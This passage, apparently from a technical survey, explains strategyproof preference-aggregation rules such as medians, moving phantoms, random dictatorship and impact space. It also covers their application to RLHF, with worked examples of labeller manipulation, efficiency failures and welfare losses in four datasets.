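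Strategyproofness depends on the choice of formula. If the rule minimised the sum of squared distances instead, it would pick the mean, and party 3 could gain by exaggerating because a more extreme report would move the mean closer to its ideal. This is true even though, on a single scale, both formulas give each party the same ranking of outcomes. The median's strategyproofness is consistent with Kikuchi and Koriyama's theorem because the theorem assumes that almost any combination of rewards can occur, whereas here a party's ideal split determines all of its rewards.

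For three or more projects, Freeman and colleagues generalise Moulin's rules by letting the phantoms move. The phantoms start at 0 and rise towards 1. For each project, the rule takes the median of the reports and phantoms, and the phantoms stop once these medians add up to 1. Although the reports influence where the phantoms stop, Freeman and colleagues prove that every such rule is strategyproof. In the welfare-maximising rule, which is the only efficient one in the family, the phantoms rise one after another.

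The median heavily favours majorities. If 100 voters want all the money for one project and 99 want it all for another, the first project gets everything. A proportional rule would split the money 100 to 99. Freeman and colleagues propose one, the independent markets rule, whose phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise.

That rule is strategyproof and unanimous but violates weak Pareto. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one party wants (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the other wants (0.8, 0, 0.2). The three phantoms stop at 0, 0.3 and 0.6. The first project gets 0.6, the median of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, and each of the others gets 0.2. Both parties would prefer (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which reduces each party's distance from its ideal budget from 0.4 to 0.2. So being onto implies weak Pareto for strict rankings and on a single scale, but not for budgets with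 three projects.

Freeman and colleagues suspected a general conflict between efficiency and proportionality. Brandt and colleagues confirmed it by proving that, with more than two projects, no rule is strategyproof, efficient and proportional when parties judge budgets by total absolute distance.

That measure may also describe people's preferences poorly. Brandt and colleagues imagine someone who wants a conference's time split 10%, 40% and 50% between three countries. A split of 0%, 45% and 55% is good by total distance, even though the first country gets no time. If parties instead judge a budget by the project that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal share, all three properties become compatible, and the rule that achieves this maximises the product of the parties' rewards. The moving-phantom rules also depend on the original measure. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with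 Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that these rules stop being strategyproof when the parties may have any single-peaked preferences.

### How averaging compares

Averaging the proposals is proportional and easy to explain, but parties can manipulate it. It is efficient when there are two projects or two parties. Elkind and colleagues show that it can violate strong Pareto efficiency when there are three projects and three parties. Suppose the proposals are (0, 1/2, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Choosing the first party's proposal instead reduces that party's distance from 1/3 to 0, while the other two parties stay at a distance of 1.

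With more projects, averaging can violate weak Pareto as well. Suppose a budget is divided equally between three districts with three projects each, and the parties swap roles so that a different party gains in each district. Every party's total distance is then 7/9 under the average and 6/9 after the same switch is made in each district, so all three prefer the alternative.

Strategyproof rules sometimes have to be far from the average. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) considers strategyproof rules that are continuous and treat all parties and projects alike. It shows that with three projects, there are proposals for which every such rule gives a budget at a distance of 2/3 from the average. The largest possible distance between two budgets is 2.

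Elkind and colleagues still consider averaging the better choice in some settings, such as a large conference, where people can hardly predict one another's proposals and so would struggle to find a lie that benefits them. Members of a family or a small organisation know each other well enough to try. There is some evidence that people don't always exploit a manipulable rule. In an experiment described in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, participants often reported sincerely under a rule that rescales the medians to add up to 1, even though that rule isn't strategyproof.

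## The median applied feature by feature

Median budget shares may not add up to the whole budget, which is why Freeman and colleagues needed moving phantoms. This problem does not arise if each feature of an outcome can be set independently. Suppose an outcome $z$ is a list of $d$ features, each between −1 and 1, and every combination is available, so the outcomes fill a box. Rewards are linear, so party $i$ values $z$ at $\theta_i \cdot z$.

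### A separate vote on each feature

With $k$ parties, the rule takes the median reported weight on each feature and picks the best outcome for those medians:

$$m_j = \operatorname{med}(\theta_{1j}, \dots, \theta_{kj}), \qquad f(\theta)_j = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } m_j > 0, \\ -1 & \text{if } m_j < 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose for now that the number of parties is odd and that no party gives any feature a weight of zero. The median is then positive exactly when most parties want more of the feature, so the rule amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

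This rule is strategyproof. A party's reward is a sum with one term per feature, and its report on one feature doesn't affect the others, so we can check each feature separately. Suppose a party wants more of a feature. If the median is positive, the party already has what it wants. If it is negative, a majority of the parties report negative weights. This party isn't one of them, so it can't change that majority by reporting a larger positive weight. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this result as a first step towards an algorithm for RLHF.

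The rule is also unanimous. If all parties report the same weights, those weights are the medians, and the rule picks the parties' shared favourite.

With an even number of parties, taking the midpoint of the two middle reports would let parties gain by exaggerating, as it did with budgets. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports avoids this.

### An outcome that everyone would give up

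Suppose three parties have weights (−3, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, −3). Each party strongly wants less of one feature and mildly wants more of the other two. The median weight on every feature is 1, so the rule sets every feature to +1. This gives party 1 a reward of −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, and the other two parties get the same. Setting every feature to −1 would give each party 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the rule violates weak Pareto.

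| Outcome | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), the rule's choice | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| (−1, 1, 1) | 5 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 3 | 3 | −5 | 1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The table omits four corners of the box, which differ from those shown only in which party gets which reward. The rule's choice has the lowest total reward. On each feature, two parties gain 1 from a setting of +1 and the third loses 3, but the rule still picks +1 because it counts only how many parties prefer each setting, not how much they gain or lose.

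No party can improve its result by lying alone. Party 1 can't change the first feature, because the other two parties want it at +1. It can flip the second or third feature, but its reward would fall from −1 to −3, or to −5 if it flipped both. But two parties can gain by lying together. If party 1 claims to want less of the second feature and party 2 claims to want less of the first, the outcome becomes (−1, −1, 1). Each of them then gets 3, and party 3 gets −5.

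With an odd number of parties, this failure can occur only with at least three features. If there are only two, the majorities on the two features must have a party in common. That party gets its favourite outcome, so any change would hurt it. With an even number of parties, two features are enough. Suppose two parties have weights (−1, 2) and (2, −1), and the rule takes the lower report on each feature. The rule then sets both features to −1, which gives each party −1, although setting both to +1 would give each party 1.

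On the full domain of strict rankings, every strategyproof and onto rule satisfies weak Pareto. To see why the proof fails here, suppose that only the eight corners are available. The rule is then onto, because it picks any corner that all parties want. Suppose it chooses $y = (1, 1, 1)$ when everyone prefers $x = (-1, -1, -1)$. In the proof, the parties switch, one at a time, to a ranking with $x$ first and $y$ second. No linear reward produces that ranking, because a party whose favourite is $x$ has only negative weights, which makes $y$ its least favourite of the eight corners.

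Suppose party 1 instead switches to weights (−1, −1, −1), which do put $x$ first. The medians become 1, −1 and −1, so the outcome changes from $y$ to (1, −1, −1). In the original proof, the outcome could not change, because a party with the new ranking would have preferred $y$ to the new outcome and could have got it by submitting party 1's old report. But a party with weights (−1, −1, −1) values the new outcome at 1 and $y$ at −3, so it has no reason to submit the old report.

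### When features depend on one another

The feature-wise median may not be strategyproof when the outcomes don't fill a box. Suppose three labellers must choose between action $a$, with features (1, 1), and action $b$, with features (0, 0). Their weights are (2, −1), (6, −4) and (0, −3), so $a$ is worth 1, 2 and −3 to them, and $b$ is worth 0 to everyone. The medians are 2 and −3, which give $a$ a score of −1, so the rule picks $b$. If labeller 1 reports (6, −1) instead, the medians become 6 and −3, the score for $a$ rises to 3, and the rule picks $a$. Each action has either both features or neither, so labeller 1 can offset the low median on the second feature by exaggerating their weight on the first.

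Kleine Buening and colleagues assume only that a policy's average features across all prompts can take any value in a box. This is weaker than assuming a box for each prompt, which with ten features would require responses at all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. That is implausible for many pairs of features, since a response can hardly be both very detailed and very short. Suppose instead that the responses to half the prompts differ only in humour, and the responses to the other half differ only in formality. A policy can then set average humour and average formality independently, even though no single prompt offers every combination.

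### Labellers with a stake in the result

In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, each of $k$ labellers receives $n$ fixed comparisons. Labellers can lie only through the weights that generate their labels, and can't flip labels after seeing them. The model excludes flipping because it would make lying hard to distinguish from correcting noise. A labeller whose random label contradicted their true preference could gain by correcting it. The developers want the policy with the highest average reward for the labellers, whom they take to represent the wider population, and they don't use payments to encourage honesty.

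The lies described earlier against the sum and the max-min rule are attacks on the published methods Pessimistic Social Welfare, which maximises a cautious estimate of the average reward, and MaxMin-RLHF. In the proof that a single labeller can destroy almost all of the total reward under Pessimistic Social Welfare, the labeller falsely claims to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

Suppose eleven labellers choose between two actions, each described by three features. Ten labellers have a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others, while labeller 1 has a weight of 1 on the second and 0 on the others. Action $a$ has features (0.99, 0, 0), and action $b$ has features (0, 0.1, 0.995).

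| | Total for $a$ | Total for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Labeller 1 reports (0, 0, 10) | 9.9 | 9.95 |

The lie makes $b$ win. Labeller 1's true reward rises from 0 to 0.1, and the true total falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

This example works only if labeller 1 can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. The general proof likewise makes the honest labellers' preferences weaker as their number grows, so that one liar can always outweigh them. If every report had to have length 1, labeller 1 could add at most about 1 to the total for $b$, and $a$ would still win. Taking medians also prevents the lie from working, because ten of the eleven labellers report 0 on the third feature.

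### The limit of 1/k

Without the box assumption, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, or 10% with ten labellers. This is the worst-case loss of $(k-1)/k$ mentioned earlier. For methods that don't use chance, it follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a strategyproof method must either be a dictatorship or be limited to at most two actions. The earlier example with ten labellers showed how much a dictatorship can lose, and a method limited to two actions can do even worse if both are worthless to all labellers.

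For randomized rules, the proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues relies on the claim that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two outcomes. But Gibbard's 1978 theorem also allows rules in which one labeller's report determines a lottery. For example, a rule could toss a coin between labeller 1's two favourite actions. This rule is strategyproof, since naming any other pair would make labeller 1 worse off, but it isn't one of those mixtures.

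In the proof's test case for these mixtures, each labeller has a different favourite action, but all share a second choice that they value almost as highly. The coin toss picks this second choice half the time. With ten labellers, the expected total is about (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5 out of a possible 10, so the rule achieves about 55% of the optimum, far above the claimed limit of 10%.

We can still obtain the limit of $1/k$ from a different case. Suppose each labeller values $N$ private actions at almost 1, which nobody else values, and every labeller also values one shared action at almost 1. We can't tell from a single labeller's report which of its $N + 1$ good actions is the shared one. If we assign the actions to these roles at random, a rule that follows one labeller's report picks the shared action with an average probability of at most $1/(N+1)$. When there are many actions, a rule limited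 to two outcomes is also unlikely to include the shared one. Any other action has a total value of about 1, compared with about $k$ for the shared action. As $N$ grows, the rule can therefore achieve no more than about $1/k$ of the optimum.

In these cases, the available outcomes don't fill a box, so a strategyproof rule may do better when they do.

### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the feature-wise median to noisy labels in an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the list of weights that makes a labeller's observed choices most probable. The algorithm has five steps:

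1. Compute the MLE for each labeller separately.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence set, a region that very probably contains the weights the labeller used.
3. Collect every list of feature-wise medians that can result from taking one list of weights from each set.
4. Score each policy by its lowest reward under any of these medians.
5. Pick the policy with the highest score.

Steps 4 and 5 make the algorithm pessimistic, since it evaluates each policy by the worst plausible case. Pessimism is a standard precaution when learning from a fixed dataset, but here it gives labellers a small incentive to lie.

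Suppose three labellers' weights on a single feature have confidence intervals of 0.2 to 0.6, −0.1 to 0.3, and −0.9 to −0.5. The median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. A positive setting would be harmful if the median were −0.1, and a negative one would be harmful if it were 0.3, so the algorithm sets the feature to 0. Labeller 2, whose true weight is 0.1, would prefer +1. If it labels as though its weight were 0.5, its interval moves to about 0.3 to 0.7. The median is then at least 0.2, so the algorithm picks +1, and labeller 2 gains 0.1.

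Exaggeration helps in this way only if the labeller's honest interval includes zero. With intervals 0.4 wide, the labeller's true weight can then be at most 0.4, which limits the gain from exaggerating. More data narrows the intervals and reduces the possible gain. With perfect information, the algorithm becomes the plain feature-wise median and is exactly strategyproof.

The general bound, which holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, is

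$$\text{gain from lying} \;\le\; C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Estimating the weights gets harder with more features and easier with more comparisons. Halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons per labeller.

The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly labeller $i$'s comparisons cover the features that policies can change. If there are two features and the paired outputs typically differ by 1 on each, independently, then $\kappa_i$ is about 1.4. If they typically differ by only 0.1 on the second feature, $\kappa_i$ rises to about 10. Labellers can't influence $\kappa_i$ because it depends on the comparisons they receive, not on their labels. The bound requires good coverage of every policy because a lie could lead to any of them.

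The constant $C$ can also be large. It is proportional to $2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}$, where $L$ and $B$ are the maximum lengths allowed for feature and weight vectors. This expression is about 5 when $LB = 1$ and about 150 when $LB = 5$. When a labeller almost always prefers the same output, it is hard to estimate from the labels how strong the preference is.

If all labellers are honest, the algorithm's average reward falls short of the optimum by at most

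$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; C_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the mean. The second is the loss from estimation error. Its coverage factor, $\kappa^*$, concerns only the best policy, as is usual in this kind of learning. The factor of $k$ arises because the proof replaces the labellers' true weights with estimates one at a time and adds up the errors. This factor remains even if all labellers have identical rewards. If the number of labellers doubled, each would have to provide four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term roughly constant.

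The same bound holds if labellers follow any strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign, and exaggeration helps the algorithm by moving the confidence sets away from zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend all these bounds to tasks with a sequence of actions. Their March 2025 preprint has proofs of the bounds but no experiments.

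### Why more labellers may not help

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons increase. The three-party example contradicts this. Suppose a large population contains equal numbers of people with weights (−3, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, −3), and developers draw labellers from it at random. On each feature, the mean weight is close to (−3 + 1 + 1)/3 = −1/3, but the median is 1 because two thirds of the population have that weight.

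With enough comparisons, the algorithm sets every feature to +1, which gives each labeller −1. The optimal policy sets every feature to −1 and gives each labeller 1. The average loss is therefore 2, however many labellers there are. Adding labellers makes the bad outcome more likely. With 101 labellers and perfect estimates, the algorithm picks it more than 99% of the time.

The first term of the welfare bound relies on a lemma about how far the median weights can be from the mean weights. The lemma assumes that labellers are independent draws from one distribution in which extreme weights are rare. The median and mean then converge as the sample grows, but they may converge to different values. The proof treats the chance that a labeller's weight is well above the mean as much smaller than one half, but in this population two thirds of labellers have a weight 4/3 above the mean.

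The population satisfies the lemma's stated conditions, so the lemma needs another assumption. It would be enough for each feature's weights to be symmetric around their mean, since the median would then equal the mean. When the possible outcomes form a box, the median picks the optimal one as long as it has the same sign as the mean on each feature. Even this weaker condition fails when a minority cares intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes, as with the students who needed information about the Pell Grant.

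### Rules that no other strategyproof rule improves on

Modifying the feature-wise median to switch to (−1, −1, −1) whenever everyone prefers it to the median's choice gives the three parties a better outcome, but it also lets a party gain by misreporting its weights. Suppose party 1's true weights are (−1, −1, −1), and the others are unchanged. If party 1 reports honestly, the outcome is (1, −1, −1), and party 1 gets 1. Party 2 prefers this outcome to (−1, −1, −1), so the rule doesn't switch. But if party 1 reports (−3, 1, 1), everyone appears to prefer (−1, −1, −1) to the median's choice, so the rule switches and party 1 gets 3.

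When strategyproofness and efficiency conflict, a designer can look for a strategyproof rule that no other strategyproof rule dominates. One rule dominates another if every party does at least as well under it at every profile and some party does strictly better at at least one profile. Bonifacio (2025) studies these undominated rules in *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences*.

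This standard excludes constant rules that have an obvious improvement. Suppose a rule always picks action $c$ from the earlier example. A designer could instead ask the labellers whether they prefer $a$, and switch to $a$ only if they all say yes. The new rule is strategyproof, never makes anyone worse off than under $c$, and sometimes makes everyone better off.

The feature-wise median meets the standard if only the corners of the box are available, the number of parties is odd and no weight is zero. To prove this, suppose that another strategyproof rule $g$ dominates the median rule. At some profile, $g$ picks a corner $x$ and the median rule picks a different corner. The two corners differ on some feature $j$. We then change the parties' weights one party at a time, keeping the weight on $j$ fixed and adding a large amount to every other weight in the direction that favours $x$.

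Each change makes $x$ more attractive compared with every corner that differs from $x$ on a feature other than $j$, and it doesn't affect the comparison with the corner that differs only on $j$. If the outcome of $g$ moved away from $x$, the party could gain by lying either before or after the change. So $g$ still picks $x$ after all the changes. All parties now agree with $x$ on every feature except $j$, so the median rule picks a corner that differs from $x$ only on $j$. A majority prefers the median rule's setting of $j$ and is therefore worse off under $g$, so $g$ doesn't dominate the median rule.

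Bonifacio considers a different problem, in which people divide fixed amounts of several goods. Each person has an ideal amount of each good and cares only about their own share. No rule for this problem can be strategyproof and efficient while also giving people with the same preferences equally good shares. Bonifacio credits Amorós with showing in 2002 that even with two people, every strategyproof and efficient rule is dictatorial.

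The uniform rule is a natural strategyproof rule. If people want more of a good than there is, the rule caps everyone's share at the same level. For example, if three people want 2, 6 and 8 units and there are 12, a cap of 5 gives them 2, 5 and 5. The person who wants 8 can't get more by asking for 10. If people want less than there is, the rule sets a minimum share instead.

Applying this rule to each good separately can miss beneficial trades, as the feature-wise median did. Suppose two people share 10 units of each of two goods. One values $x$ units of the first good and $y$ of the second at $3\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, and the other values them at $\sqrt{x} + 3\sqrt{y}$. Each person wants as much of both goods as possible, so the uniform rule gives each 5 units of each good, a share they both value at about 8.9. If they traded so that each had 9 units of the good they care about more and 1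 of the other, both would value their share at 10.

Bonifacio nevertheless proves that no other strategyproof rule dominates the uniform rule among rules that base a person's share on that person's ideal amounts and ignore the rest of their preferences. The proof uses two further properties of the uniform rule. First, it gives everyone their ideal amounts whenever these add up exactly to the supply. Second, if a change in one person's preferences gives that person more of a good, nobody else gets more of it. Any strategyproof rule with both properties is undominated in this sense. The uniform rule is the only undominated rule that has the second property and treats people with the same preferences equally. Anno and Sasaki had shown in 2013 that, when there are two people, it is the only undominated rule with equal treatment.

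## Random dictatorship and averaged outcomes

A dictatorship is strategyproof and efficient, but only one party's report counts. A random dictatorship uses chance to share this power. The designer fixes a probability $\lambda_i$ for each party in advance, and the rule draws one party with these probabilities and picks that party's favourite outcome.

Suppose the rule is equally likely to draw either of the two labellers from the earlier example. Labeller 1's favourite action is $b$ and labeller 2's is $a$. Labeller 1 therefore expects 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8, and labeller 2 expects 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

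A party's report matters only if the rule draws that party, and the rule then picks the favourite that the party reported. No party can do better than report its true favourite, so the rule is strategyproof. Labeller 1 gains nothing here from the lie it used against the sum, reporting (1, −1), because $b$ is already its favourite.

The rule is also ex post efficient, meaning that the outcome the lottery selects is always Pareto efficient. That outcome is the drawn party's favourite, so any change would make that party worse off. As with an ordinary dictatorship, this assumes that the party has only one favourite or that the rule chooses a Pareto efficient outcome among the tied favourites.

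### The theorems of Gibbard and Hylland

A party's ranking of outcomes doesn't determine how it compares lotteries. Someone who ranks three outcomes in the order $x, y, z$ may or may not prefer $y$ for certain to a coin toss between $x$ and $z$. Gibbard therefore counted a rule that produces lotteries as strategyproof only if no lie can raise a party's expected reward under any reward function that fits its true ranking.

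In 1977 Gibbard proved a theorem for parties who may report any strict ranking of at least three outcomes. As Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) summarise it in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*, every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of unilateral rules, which depend on only one party's report, and duple rules, which only choose between two fixed outcomes. If the rule must also be ex post efficient, it is a random dictatorship.

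The efficiency part follows quickly from the other part. When all parties rank $z$ first, a duple rule for $x$ and $y$ picks an alternative that everyone likes less than $z$, so an efficient mixture can't include that rule. In an efficient mixture, a unilateral rule that depends on party 1's report must pick party 1's favourite when the other parties share party 1's ranking. Since the other parties' reports don't affect the rule, it must always pick party 1's favourite.

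Efficiency excludes some appealing rules. One draws two outcomes at random and holds a majority vote between them. It is strategyproof and treats all parties alike. But if all parties rank three outcomes in the order $x, y, z$, the rule draws $y$ and $z$ a third of the time and then picks $y$, although everyone prefers $x$.

With lotteries, a strategyproof rule can respond to how strongly a party feels. For example, it could let party 1 choose between $y$ for certain and a coin toss between $x$ and $z$. If party 1 prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, its choice depends on how much it likes $y$. The economist Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that efficiency excludes these rules too. If parties may report any rewards for at least three outcomes, with no two outcomes tied, every strategyproof and ex post efficient rule is a random dictatorship.

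Both theorems assume that parties can hold any ranking or reward function. Linear rewards are a narrower domain, so other rules can also be strategyproof.

### When an average can replace a lottery

Under linear rewards, a party's expected reward from a lottery depends only on the lottery's average features:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_i \cdot \phi(x)\big] = \theta_i \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x)\big].$$

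In the two-labeller example, a coin toss between $a$ and $b$ has average features (5/8, 1/4). An action with these features would give the labellers 5/8 and 1/4 for certain, the same as their expected rewards from the toss. If such an action is available, the rule can pick it instead of tossing a coin.

As mentioned earlier, a fixed weighted average of the parties' favourite points escapes the dictatorship theorem of Chen and Wang when points inside the convex body are available. They prove in one line that this rule is strategyproof. Let $x(p_i)$ be the best point for a party with weights $p_i$. If party $i$ reports $r_i$ instead of its true $p_i$, only its own term in the average changes, so honesty is better by

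$$\lambda_i\, p_i \cdot \big(x(p_i) - x(r_i)\big) \ge 0.$$

The inequality holds because $x(p_i)$ is by definition party $i$'s best available point. The rule is also unanimous, since the average of identical points is that point.

On a single scale, parties could manipulate averaging because each wanted the average close to its peak. With linear rewards, a party always wants the outcome further in its own direction, and an honest report already contributes the furthest available point in that direction.

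### What two parties on a disc lose

Averaging can be wasteful. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and two parties have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Outcome | Reward to party 1 | Reward to party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), party 1's favourite | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), party 2's favourite | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both parties prefer (0.71, 0.71) to the average, so the averaging rule violates weak Pareto even though it is strategyproof and unanimous.

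A random dictatorship that tosses a coin between the two parties' favourites gives each party an expected reward of 0.5. It is ex post efficient, because both possible outcomes are efficient. But it isn't ex ante efficient, which would require that no other lottery or certain outcome be better in expectation. Before the toss, both parties would prefer (0.71, 0.71), so it fails even the weak version of ex ante efficiency. "Ex ante" here means before the toss, when the parties already know their own preferences. Kikuchi and Koriyama used the term for an earlier stage, before the parties know them.

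The loss depends on how much the parties disagree. If their directions differ by an angle $\alpha$, the average gives each party $\cos^2(\alpha/2)$, while the best equal compromise gives each $\cos(\alpha/2)$. The average therefore gives each party 87% of what the compromise would at 60°, 71% at 90°, 50% at 120° and 9% at 170°. If the parties want exactly opposite things, nothing is lost, because no outcome is better for both than the average.

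Moving the average outwards to the edge of the disc to correct this produces the halfway rule described earlier, under which a party can gain by exaggerating its direction. Under plain averaging, when party 2 reports honestly, party 1 can reach only the points on a circle of radius 1/2 centred on (0, 1/2). The best of these for party 1 is (1/2, 1/2), which it gets by telling the truth.

### Impact space

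*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* applies averaging to AI systems that answer many queries. In each query $z$, the system chooses between two responses, whose features differ by a vector $\alpha_z$. If a system with parameters $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $P_\theta(z)$, its impact is

$$\psi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(P_\theta(z) - \tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

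The average is over the queries the system will face in use. Person $i$'s welfare is $\theta_i \cdot \psi(\theta)$, which measures how much better the system is for that person than tossing a coin on every query. Two systems with the same impact are therefore equally good for everyone, even if they answer particular queries differently.

Suppose two queries occur equally often. In the first query, the first response has 2 more units of feature 1 than the second response, and in the second query it has 2 more units of feature 2. If the system picks the first response with probability $q_1$ in the first query and $q_2$ in the second, its impact is $(q_1 - 1/2,\ q_2 - 1/2)$. The possible impacts fill a square whose corners are the impacts of systems that never randomise. With more queries, the impact space can have more sides or dimensions, but it is always convex and symmetric about the origin.

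Suppose three people have weights (3, 1), (−1, 2) and (1, −2). On each query, two of them want the first response and one wants the second. A random dictatorship that gives each person an equal chance therefore picks the first response with probability 2/3 on each query, and its impact is (1/6, 1/6). A majority vote on each query always picks the first response, so its impact is (1/2, 1/2).

| Rule | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
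|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 2/3 | 1/6 | −1/6 | 2/3 |
| Majority vote on each query | 2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 2 |

In this example, the majority vote also maximises total welfare. The random dictatorship achieves a third of that total, but it harms person 3 less.

### Menus and votes on queries

Chen and Wang's proof relied on the menu of outcomes a party can obtain by varying its report. *Algorithmic Impact* uses menus to characterise every strategyproof rule in impact space. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each person their favourite impact from a menu that depends only on the other people's reports.

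Under the random dictatorship above, person 1's menu consists of the four corners of a square one third the size of the full one. If they report honestly, they get the corner they like best, (1/6, 1/6). Different people's menus must be compatible, because the rule has to pick a single impact that is everyone's favourite from their own menu. Nobody has found an explicit description of all the rules that do this, even for lotteries over a finite list of outcomes.

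The paper therefore studies one family of rules, in which people vote on each query separately. The rule for a query can be a majority vote, a supermajority vote, or a random choice in which each response's probability equals its share of the votes. The only requirements are that an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and that a unanimous vote always wins. Every such rule is unanimous, and it is strategyproof for the same reason as the feature-wise median, with queries in place of features.

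Unlike the feature-wise median, these rules don't need a box of outcomes. In the earlier example without a box, labeller 1 changed the winner by exaggerating one weight, but labellers can't exaggerate in a simple vote between the two actions. However, the method assumes that each query offers only two responses.

Voting on queries is still not efficient in general. Suppose three people vote on three features, each of which can be set to −1 or +1, and have the weights (−3, 1, 1), (1, −3, 1) and (1, 1, −3), for which the feature-wise median failed. A random dictatorship gives each person a one-third chance of a reward of 5 and a two-thirds chance of −3, or −1/3 on average. This is better than the −1 that each gets from a majority vote. But all three would do better if the system ignored their preferences. A coin toss on every feature would give each person 0 on average, and setting every feature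 to −1 would give each person 1.

### One model for many people

The obvious way to run a random dictatorship is to train a separate model for each person and draw one at random for each query. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that a single model can usually give each person the same expected welfare as this random draw. Every impact strictly inside impact space corresponds to exactly one set of parameters, apart from changes that don't affect any query, so such a model exists whenever the random dictatorship's average impact lies strictly inside the space.

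In the example with two queries, a linear model with weights of about (0.35, 0.35) picks the first response two thirds of the time on each query, as required. If all three people agreed on one of the queries, the impact would lie on an edge of the square. The model would need an infinite weight to be certain of its answer to that query, so developers could only approximate that impact.

Ordinary RLHF on pooled labels comes close to random dictatorship if the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, and if the system chooses between responses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to them. At the minimum of the loss, the responses the system chooses then have the same average features as those the labellers chose. The system therefore has the same impact as one that answers each query by asking a random labeller. Asking a random labeller is a random dictatorship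 if labellers always choose the response they prefer and each provides the same share of the labels for every query.

This result is consistent with the earlier finding that labellers can manipulate a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons, because the two systems choose outputs differently. The earlier system always picked the output with the highest fitted reward, so a false label could change the winner even if the label compared two other outputs. This system chooses at random between two responses, and a false label makes it more likely to pick a response that the labeller dislikes.

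Real choices are noisier, which gives labellers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one of ten labellers values a response at 1 more than the alternative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they pick it 73% of the time. If they labelled as though the difference were 3, they would pick it 95% of the time and make the system about 2 percentage points more likely to choose it. Exaggerating more always helps a little more, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal. The possible gain shrinks as labellers' honest choices become more consistent.

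### Welfare losses in four datasets

The disc example showed that the loss from a random dictatorship can approach 100% when the parties are nearly opposed. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that this can happen whatever probabilities the designer chooses, if at least two people count towards total welfare and the impact space has at least two dimensions. In the proof, people have strong preferences that cancel out in the total, plus a weak preference that they all share. Only the shared preference affects the total, but each person's favourite impact depends almost entirely on their strong preference.

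The paper estimates how much welfare is lost in practice by fitting linear rewards to people's choices in four datasets. People chose between patients who needed a kidney, between recipients of donated food, between two responses from a language model, and between groups of characters in trolley problems, where saving one group means sacrificing another. The table compares a random dictatorship that gives everyone an equal chance of being the dictator with the rule that maximises total welfare.

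| Dataset | People | Features | Average majority margin | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Not stated | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language model responses (Community Alignment) | 2,387 | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food distribution (412 Food Rescue) | 19 | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems (Moral Machine) | Not stated | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

A margin of 0.66 corresponds to an average split of 83% to 17%. The loss was smaller in datasets with larger majorities, which makes sense because a random dictatorship follows the minority only when it picks someone from the minority. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed in how much they cared about each. This agreement doesn't fully explain the losses, because the loss was larger for food distribution than for language model responses, where people disagreed more about what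 was good.

The paper gives sample sizes for the other two datasets only in a separate test of whether rewards are linear, which used 77 people for kidneys and 200 for trolley problems. The linear rewards predicted between 74% and 88% of held-out choices in three of the datasets. For trolley problems they predicted only 60%, and the probabilities they assigned had a worse logarithmic score than a constant guess of 50%. Some of the apparent disagreement in the trolley dataset may therefore be estimation error, and its figure of 41.8% is the least reliable of the four.

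More flexible rewards, which let the value of a feature level off or accelerate, predicted choices better overall only for kidneys. Even there, acting on the linear rewards would have reduced total welfare by only about 1%.

Averages across people also hide some harm. On Community Alignment, some people were worse off than under a coin toss, whether the system maximised total welfare, used pooled RLHF or followed a random dictatorship. When people's choices were nearly deterministic, the random dictatorship produced the least variation in welfare between people, as in the three-person example.

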